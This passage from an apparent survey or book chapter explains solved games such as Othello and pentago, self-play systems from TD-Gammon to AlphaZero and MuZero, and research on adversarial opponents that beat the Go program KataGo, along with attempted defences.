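Expert players had long expected perfect play in Othello to end in a draw, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had not. In Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), he called the draw a coincidence, since so many final scores are possible and the first move matters. Yamana doubted that the result would change how people play, because nobody could memorise all the best moves.

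This is a weak solution, and Takizawa describes it as only just meeting the standard. His program looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax for the rest, which can take a long time in some positions. The program never loses, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder.

John Kominek raised the main technical criticism on the chess programming forum TalkChess, in the thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023). Engines often discard unpromising moves without proof, which makes them stronger in ordinary play but would invalidate a solution. Kominek could not tell from the paper whether Takizawa had switched off every such shortcut. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the standard program already switches them off in its final search. He then read the modified code and approved it. The change affects only the preliminary searches that help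 determine which moves Edax tries first.

Another member, who posts as syzygy, doubted that the change made Edax faster. In Delorme's test on 37 positions, it reduced the number of positions searched by less than half a per cent. This criticism concerns efficiency and does not affect the validity of the proof. Delorme reviewed the program, and his earlier tests on thousands of positions support its endgame solver, but neither the review nor the tests recheck the 1.5 billion individual results. Takizawa published the code and data so that others can recompute the results. Most of his calculations ran on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors.

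### A solution that punishes mistakes

In his 2023 paper, Takizawa also proposed a degree of solution between weak and strong. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when either player follows a fixed choice of perfect moves and the other plays anything. A program using it can take full advantage of each mistake by its opponent, but the solution need not cover positions that would arise only after the program's own mistakes.

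Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, tests the idea on Othello with a six-by-six board:

| Type of solution | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| weak | 1.3 billion |
| semi-strong | 43 billion |
| strong | at least 4.47 trillion, unfinished |

The last figure comes from an attempt to list every position, which ran out of storage at 25 discs. The semi-strong solution required 32 times as many positions as the weak one, but the program needs only 97 million of them to play. The rest are included so that others can check the proof. Nobody has yet produced a semi-strong solution for the full-sized board.

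### Other solved games

Three smaller games show how the method depends on the game. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid and try to line up four. In nine men's morris, each side places nine pieces and then moves them along lines, removing an enemy piece whenever it gets three in a row. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row on a six-by-six board, and on each turn they place a stone and then rotate one quarter of the board.

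| Game | Positions | Method | Result | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | search with strategic rules in 1988, full tables later | first player wins | strong |
| Nine men's morris | about 10^10 | retrograde analysis and an 18-ply search | draw | strong |
| Pentago | 3.0 × 10^15 | retrograde analysis from full boards | first player wins | strong |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | retrograde analysis and forward search | draw | weak |
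| Othello | about 10^28 | forward search | draw | weak |

Ralph Gasser solved nine men's morris in 1993 with a method similar to the one later used for checkers. He computed tables for the phase in which players move their pieces, then used an alpha-beta search to connect those tables to the empty board. Later researchers also computed the values for the placing phase.

Geoffrey Irving solved pentago in 2014 by working back from a full board, without any forward search. Every turn adds one stone, so the values of positions with 20 stones depend only on those with 21, and the program could hold just two such sets of positions at a time. Even so, the two largest sets would have taken 213 TB without compression. The calculation ran for four hours on 98,304 processor threads. Irving kept only the results for positions with up to 18 stones, which take up 3.7 TB, because a computer can work out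 later positions on demand.

### Why the method does not reach chess or Go

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, a computer that could solve checkers in a nanosecond would need 3,000 years to solve chess, assuming the lowest of these figures. With Plaat's estimate of 10^47, the same calculation gives about 30 billion years.

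Endgame tables are also less helpful for solving chess than for solving checkers. The complete seven-piece chess tables hold about eleven times as many positions as the ten-piece checkers tables, but those positions are much further from the start of the game. Chess begins with 32 pieces, compared with 24 in checkers, and players can keep them on the board for as long as they like, whereas checkers players must capture when they can.

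For both checkers and Othello, the number of positions searched was roughly the two-thirds power of the number in the game. Two games are too few to establish a rule, but as a rough guess, the same pattern for chess would mean searching about 10^31 positions, more than ten trillion times as many as for Othello. Even if chess had only 10^40 positions, the search would be about 300 million times larger than Othello's.

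Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reports Elon Musk's claim that chess will be entirely solved. Takizawa thinks chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. A short proof that avoided most of the search would make the position counts much less important, but nobody has found one.

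Go is much further from being solved. Erik van der Werf's program solved it on a five-by-five board in 2002, but the full board has 361 points and about 10^170 positions. The two-thirds estimate gives a search of about 10^113 positions, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The checkers tables were also useful because that game simplifies rapidly, whereas Go players keep adding stones and captures reopen parts of the board.

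## Learning from self-play in backgammon, Go and chess

Go players take turns placing stones on a board. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. For decades computers played Go poorly. Alpha-beta search had made programs superhuman at chess, checkers and Othello, but it never worked well at Go.

Go is harder to search than chess partly because it has more legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 for a typical Go position and 35 for chess. A Go game also lasts longer, about 150 plies compared with 80 in chess. With the best possible move order, an alpha-beta search to eight plies has to check about 3 million positions at that depth in chess and 7.8 billion in Go.

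A machine as fast as Deep Blue could have searched those 7.8 billion in about a minute, but it would also have needed a way to evaluate them. Counting the pieces gives a usable first estimate in chess. Go stones are all alike, though, and a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it survives, which may stay unsettled for dozens of moves. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand, and the programs that mastered the game learned one, largely from self-play.

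### TD-Gammon

Self-play had already worked in backgammon, where deep search was also impractical. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) counts 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, or several hundred continuations per ply. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate each side's chances in a position. It evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move that led to the best one.

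Training such a network is difficult because a game has 50 or 60 moves but only one result, and it is not obvious which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning, a method from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, adjusts each estimate towards the next one, since an estimate made later in the game is usually better informed. The rule is

w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) × Σ_(k=1 to t) λ^(t−k) ∇_w Y_k,

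where w stands for the network's weights, Y_t for its estimate at position t, and α for a small number that sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇_w Y_k shows how changes in the weights would alter the estimate for position k.

Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.5, and then at 0.6 one move later. The difference is 0.1, so the rule shifts the weights to raise the earlier estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, the current position's gradient counts in full, the previous one counts half, and the one before that a quarter. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y_(t+1). Over many games, information about who won spreads from the final positions back towards the opening.

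Tesauro started with random weights, so both sides played at random and games could last thousands of moves. The network still learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the number of pieces on each point played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon became much stronger when Tesauro added Neurogammon's handmade inputs, which encoded concepts that experts use, and the versions that challenged champions had these inputs.

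| Version | Games against leading players | Net result in points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The last session was against the former world champion Bill Robertie, who took the lead only in the final game. These results are closer to equality than to the superhuman level that Silver and colleagues later attributed to TD-Gammon, and dice can easily decide a 40-game session. But Robertie expected the program to be the favourite in long sessions, because it never got tired or careless. He also thought a few of its new strategies improved on how top humans played.

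The temporal-difference rule may not be the main reason for TD-Gammon's success. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, produced a competitive backgammon network without it. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against randomly altered copies of itself, and moved its weights towards a copy's when the copy won. Dice may have helped both projects by leading self-play games into positions that two similar players might otherwise never reach.

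### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs first improved through a different kind of search. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, grows the game tree selectively, returning most often to the moves that have done best so far. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: start from the position on the board and follow the most promising moves until reaching the edge of the stored tree.
2. Expansion: add a new position to the tree.
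3. Evaluation: estimate the value of the new position. Early programs did this with a rollout, a very fast and partly random game played to the end.
4. Backup: add the result to the average score and visit count of every move on the path.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays a move from the top of the tree, usually the one with the most visits. A move with few visits may have a high average only by luck.

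Rollouts avoid the evaluation problem because a finished Go game is easy to score. A single rollout means little, since both sides play badly in it, but the average of many gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Plaat recalls that the method upset researchers trained in minimax because it leaves out moves on purpose. It still beat minimax at Go by a wide margin. Programs using it reached strong amateur level, then stayed there for years.

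The selection step has to balance returning to good moves against trying neglected ones. AlphaGo picked the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that a neural network gave the move before the search began, N is the number of visits to the move, and T is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c, which AlphaGo set to 5, controls how much the program explores. Suppose a position has two moves and the search has run 100 simulations:

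| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.7 | 80 | 5 × 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.43 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 20 | 5 × 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.71 | 1.01 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because the search has examined it much less. If B's average stays at 0.30, the search returns to A after three more visits to B. If those visits raise B's average, the search stays with B longer.

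### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, added neural networks to this search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the search examines the most probable moves first. A value network estimates the result from a position, so the search does not have to rely on rollouts alone.

Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. On positions kept out of the training data, the network predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from other groups. A much simpler policy for rollouts was right only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

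A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network was harder to train. When the team used complete human games, the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so millions of positions contained far fewer independent examples. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training games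 and 0.234 on new ones.

The finished program evaluated each new position in the tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. If the network gave 0.4 and the rollout ended in a loss (−1), the combined value was (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. This program beat versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. The policy network that imitated humans also worked better inside the search than the stronger copy trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

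AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five faster, informal games, which the two sides had agreed beforehand would not count.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. The version of AlphaGo that played him in March 2016 had larger networks, and its value network had learned from games that the complete program played against itself. It won the match 4–1.

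On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, say the move overturned hundreds of years of thinking about Go. They also quote Lee, who had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" until he saw the move and then called the program creative. This is DeepMind's own account, but Plaat also reports that players now study AlphaGo's games for new ideas.

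Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo misjudged the position after his 78th move, a wedge between its stones in the centre, then played several weak moves and eventually resigned. Others later found unusual ways of playing that beat Go programs more reliably.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's developers gradually relied less on human games. David Silver, who led the research, told an audience in China in 2017 that the version playing Ke Jie had trained entirely on the self-play games of earlier versions, as Okun reported at the time. But those earlier versions had learned from people, so human knowledge still reached the new one indirectly.

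AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published later that year, started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, unlike AlphaGo, it used no human games or rollouts. Its input was only the stones on the board and the recent history of the game, without AlphaGo's handmade features. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value.

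The program still had some built-in knowledge, including the rules for legal moves and for scoring a finished game. Its network matched the board's grid structure, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

For every move in its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of tree search. The search usually found better moves than the network suggested, so the network could improve by learning to predict the outcome of the search. A better network then made the next search stronger. The training minimised

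l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, p_a is the probability the network gives move a, and π_a is the probability the search gives it, based on visit counts. The last term penalises large weights θ to prevent the network from memorising its data.

Suppose the network's value estimate was 0.2 in a game that its side won. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its visits, the second term is 0.89. That term would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the probabilities matched the shares of visits. Training therefore raises both the value estimate and the probability of the first move.

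After three days of training and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in all 100 games they played. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same method but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

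| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (played Fan Hui) | human games and self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (played Lee Sedol) | human games and self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games and self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | self-play only | 5,185 |
| the same network without search | self-play only | 3,055 |

These ratings come from DeepMind's internal tournament, so they are not comparable with chess ratings. The program still depended heavily on search, which added 2,130 points to the rating of the network playing alone. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is indirect but strong. DeepMind tested it against programs rather than people, but it easily beat Master, which had not lost a game to the professionals.

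The network had also improved, so the 100–0 result does not isolate the effect of removing human games. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In a fairer test, they trained the same kind of network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

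AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It did not always learn in the order people do. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe three main changes in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The network estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. The program no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, which would be wrong in games where pawns move only forwards. It trained one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best network only when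 a new one scored more than 55 per cent against it.

AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. These times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 16 to train the network. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play the chess games alone. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours, and this became the most widely repeated figure. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called it highly misleading because it left out the hardware.

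Romstad had further objections to the first match, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported in December 2017. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. In a statement that Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed in full, Romstad listed the problems:

- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to spend extra time, and a fixed limit made that useless.
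- The Stockfish version was a year old.
- It ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, with much too little memory for its transposition table.

In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), another commentator, Jose Camacho Collados, made the same criticism of the time limit. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that Stockfish had in effect been running on a laptop while AlphaZero had a supercomputer. He was only partly right, because AlphaZero needed thousands of chips for training but played on one machine with four.

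The full paper, published in December 2018, answered most of these complaints with a new match. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the set-up used in the Top Chess Engine Championship, and could manage its own time:

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
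| Stockfish wins | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

chess24 considered the new matches much more rigorous. Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws, and the share rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, although the longer thinking time may account for part of that, since stronger play tends to produce more draws. The critics were therefore right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero was still clearly stronger.

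AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs still ran on different hardware. Stockfish could not use the TPUs that AlphaZero was designed for, so Silver and colleagues gave each program the type of hardware that suited it. They compared one TPU to a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy.

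DeepMind's 2017 preprint also includes results from 1,200 games that began from twelve popular human openings. AlphaZero lost 24 of them. In one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games as Black and lost seven.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million, and relied on its network to choose them well. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that in many games Stockfish rated its position as fine for about twenty moves before the position quickly got worse. He compared this to the horizon effect. AlphaZero often gave up pieces for advantages that would only matter much later, and Stockfish's handmade evaluation undervalued those advantages. Stockfish's developers replaced that evaluation with a neural network in 2020, so the match is weak evidence of how AlphaZero would do against today's version.

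Romstad also suggested that volunteers might supply the computing power for an open-source program of this kind. The Leela Chess Zero project soon used volunteers' computers in this way.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. Earlier shogi programs had also used learning. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) describes how Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, fitted the 50 million parameters of his program Bonanza to 50,000 professional games. A later program, Ponanza, added self-play from 2014 and in 2017 beat the holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. Unlike these earlier programs, AlphaZero needed neither human games nor an evaluation designed for shogi.

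In Go, AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger 40-day version.

### What was general about AlphaZero

The same learning algorithm, search and type of network worked for all three games. DeepMind also kept nearly all the settings the same, except for the learning rate schedule and the amount of random exploration, which it adjusted to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

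DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game, and the network that had learned chess could not play shogi or Go. The results do not show that learning one game helped with another. DeepMind also supplied each game's rules and a way to represent its board and moves. During the search, the program used those rules to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game.

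Each trained player was therefore a narrow system, but the training method was more general than Deep Blue's, because applying it to a new game required that game's rules and a new training run instead of years of work on an evaluation function. Silver and colleagues call the method a step towards a system that can learn to master any game. In their announcement, they limit the claim to perhaps any game of perfect information, and add that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly. People have since disagreed about how much AlphaZero implies beyond games.

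MuZero, DeepMind's next program, removed the need to supply the rules for the search. AlphaZero looked ahead by applying the real rules to a position, whereas MuZero searched using a network it had trained to predict the consequences of a sequence of moves. This network only has to predict what the search uses, such as the value of a position and which moves are promising, so it does not have to reproduce the board. MuZero could therefore also learn Atari video games, for which it had no usable set of rules. It still had to play in a real environment that showed it the available moves and the result, and it trained separately for each game.

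### Hidden information

Poker and the video game StarCraft do not fit this method directly, because players cannot see all the relevant information. In poker, the value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent might hold, and that depends on how the opponent would have played each hand. A player who bets only with good cards reveals their strength by betting, so strong play includes bluffing at random. Searching from the visible position, as AlphaZero does, cannot account for this dependence on hidden cards and the opponent's strategy. Poker programs combined self-play with methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation, which gradually shifts play towards the choices that would have done better in earlier games. In StarCraft, players must also send units to find out what the opponent is doing. Plaat counts both games among the breakthroughs of learning from self-play.

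### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players had learned from AlphaGo and AlphaZero by studying their games. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a more direct attempt to find ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that the network computes internally for each position. They compared these numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two. Many such directions would be useless to a human player, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to be new, meaning more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It also had to be teachable, so another network trained on a few examples had to get better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions with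 the same concept.

Four leading grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, without any help. Next they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in such puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, although their improvement varied widely.

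The experiment had only four players and no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The test counted a move as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, which may not be the best move, and it did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards. The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or descriptions for the concepts. Even so, the experiment comes closer to Michie's standard than a tablebase does, because people improved at a task by learning from what the machine had learned.

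## How superhuman Go programs can still lose

KataGo, a free Go program by the American programmer David Wu, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Since 2019 many Go players, including professionals, have practised against it and used it to analyse their games. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat that opponent.

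### Average and worst-case strength

An Elo rating measures average strength against a pool of opponents. Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often, scoring 0.99 against 999 of them and 0.03 against the last. Its average score is 0.989, so its rating would hardly reflect its worst-case score of 0.03.

Game theorists measure worst-case strength by exploitability:

exploitability = (expected score of the best possible opponent) − (value of the game).

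If the players alternate colours, perfect play gives each side an average score of 0.5. A perfect player therefore has an exploitability of 0, and the maximum is 0.5. Nobody can calculate exploitability for full-sized Go, but a trained attacker's win rate gives a lower bound. If the attacker wins 97 per cent of its games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attacker might succeed.

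Idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to play that nobody can exploit, but in practice a program that trains only against itself never faces strategies it would not choose.

### Training the attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. The attacker learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

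The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, moved to later versions as it improved, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. A human would treat the scattered stones as dead, but the computer rules KataGo had trained on did not remove them, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them. KataGo passed anyway, with a predicted win of about 134 points, and lost by about 86. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. A simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

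The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It also worked against KataGo without the protection:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one simulation of the tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58 and 83 per cent. More search clearly helped KataGo, but no practical amount protected it from the attack.

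### Capturing a ring

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo usually has many chances to save its stones, for example by capturing part of the group around them, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker eventually captures the whole ring and wins the game.

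KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The attack works only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which the attacker builds the ring.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu offers a partial explanation. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some apparent eyes are false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill them. By a common rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because stones that look disconnected near the eye may be connected around the loop. Wu thinks the network learned shortcuts that suit ordinary groups and applies them to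 loops, which are very rare in its training games. He says nobody is entirely sure why the error occurs.

### People who used the attack

The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards, and even novices have beaten it. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot describe such a loop. The attacker's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would give it a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, far higher than any professional's.

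Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS Go server, an independently run version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Others have since used the method against several other leading programs. The attacker itself, without retraining, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other self-taught programs.

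KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, and that most experts had expected him to lose. The best human player needed a two-stone start, while an amateur who knew about rings could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The versions and time limits differed, so these figures do not measure the size of the weakness.

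A chess engine can also lose to a person who starts with a large enough advantage. An article listed in the *‘AI chess’ directory* reports that in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1, starting with an extra knight.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each one, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

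| Defence | Best attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| replacing the type of neural network | 78% |

Wu himself started the first defence in December 2022, by beginning a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and a few tenths of a per cent later. By May 2023 KataGo, playing without any search, could beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

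Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training data. Another attacker, which built a larger and longer ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network.

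For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With modest search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had already met. The ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the final version, still won 42 per cent of its games against it. A separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent of that computation and won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but the defence held it to 4 per cent when KataGo searched more deeply, with 4,096 visits.

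The third defence tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so KataGo might have judged a large ring piece by piece. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play to roughly the level of the best humans, but it lost to ring attacks too. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. Convolution alone therefore cannot explain the weakness. The researchers now suspect self-play, because the program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

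In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reported that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers lost less often to the original attacker. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a ring, the attacker won 70.4 per cent against a purely convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the mixed one. These networks had learned from human games and were much smaller than KataGo's best. The researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, although new attackers had defeated KataGo's earlier defences.

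KataGo adopted transformers in summer 2026. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is good evidence that KataGo is stronger on average, but little evidence that it defends better against attackers, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker.

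Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a defence, which helps in other settings but has not removed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two such methods made agents in a two-player task harder to exploit, but a dedicated opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. That result comes from one training run per agent.

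### Fortresses and puzzles in chess

Chess engines make a related mistake with fortresses, positions where the weaker side has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example, which became widely known in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns. Black is 29 points ahead by Shannon's piece values, and engines of the time rated it as winning for Black.

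The position is a draw if White leaves the pawn barrier alone. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are packed too tightly to move. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares, while White's pawns stand on light ones. White can therefore keep moving the king between light squares, where the bishops can never check it, until the 50-move rule ends the game. A person can see this without calculating variations. An engine that searches move by move finds no change in material, and the draw is 100 plies away. Endgame tables do not help because they don't cover positions with 17 pieces.

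In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind tried to reduce such errors with a team of AlphaZero players. They rewarded the players for playing in different styles as well as for winning. Together, the players solved twice as many difficult puzzles as a single AlphaZero, including Penrose positions. They also did better than a less varied team, so the gain did not come only from more attempts. When the researchers chose the most suitable player for each opening, the team gained about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero.

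This supports the view that ordinary self-play leaves useful ideas unexplored. But solving composed puzzles is a different test from playing against a trained attacker, which steers every game towards positions the program misjudges.

### Changing the board or the rules

A program can also go wrong without a hostile opponent if the game changes after training. By default, 35 per cent of KataGo's training games use a 19-by-19 board and only 4 per cent a 9-by-9 board. When Wu analysed the small board with the standard network, it kept changing its assessment and finding refutations of its own moves. He spent several months training a special network, which KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes as much stronger at that size.

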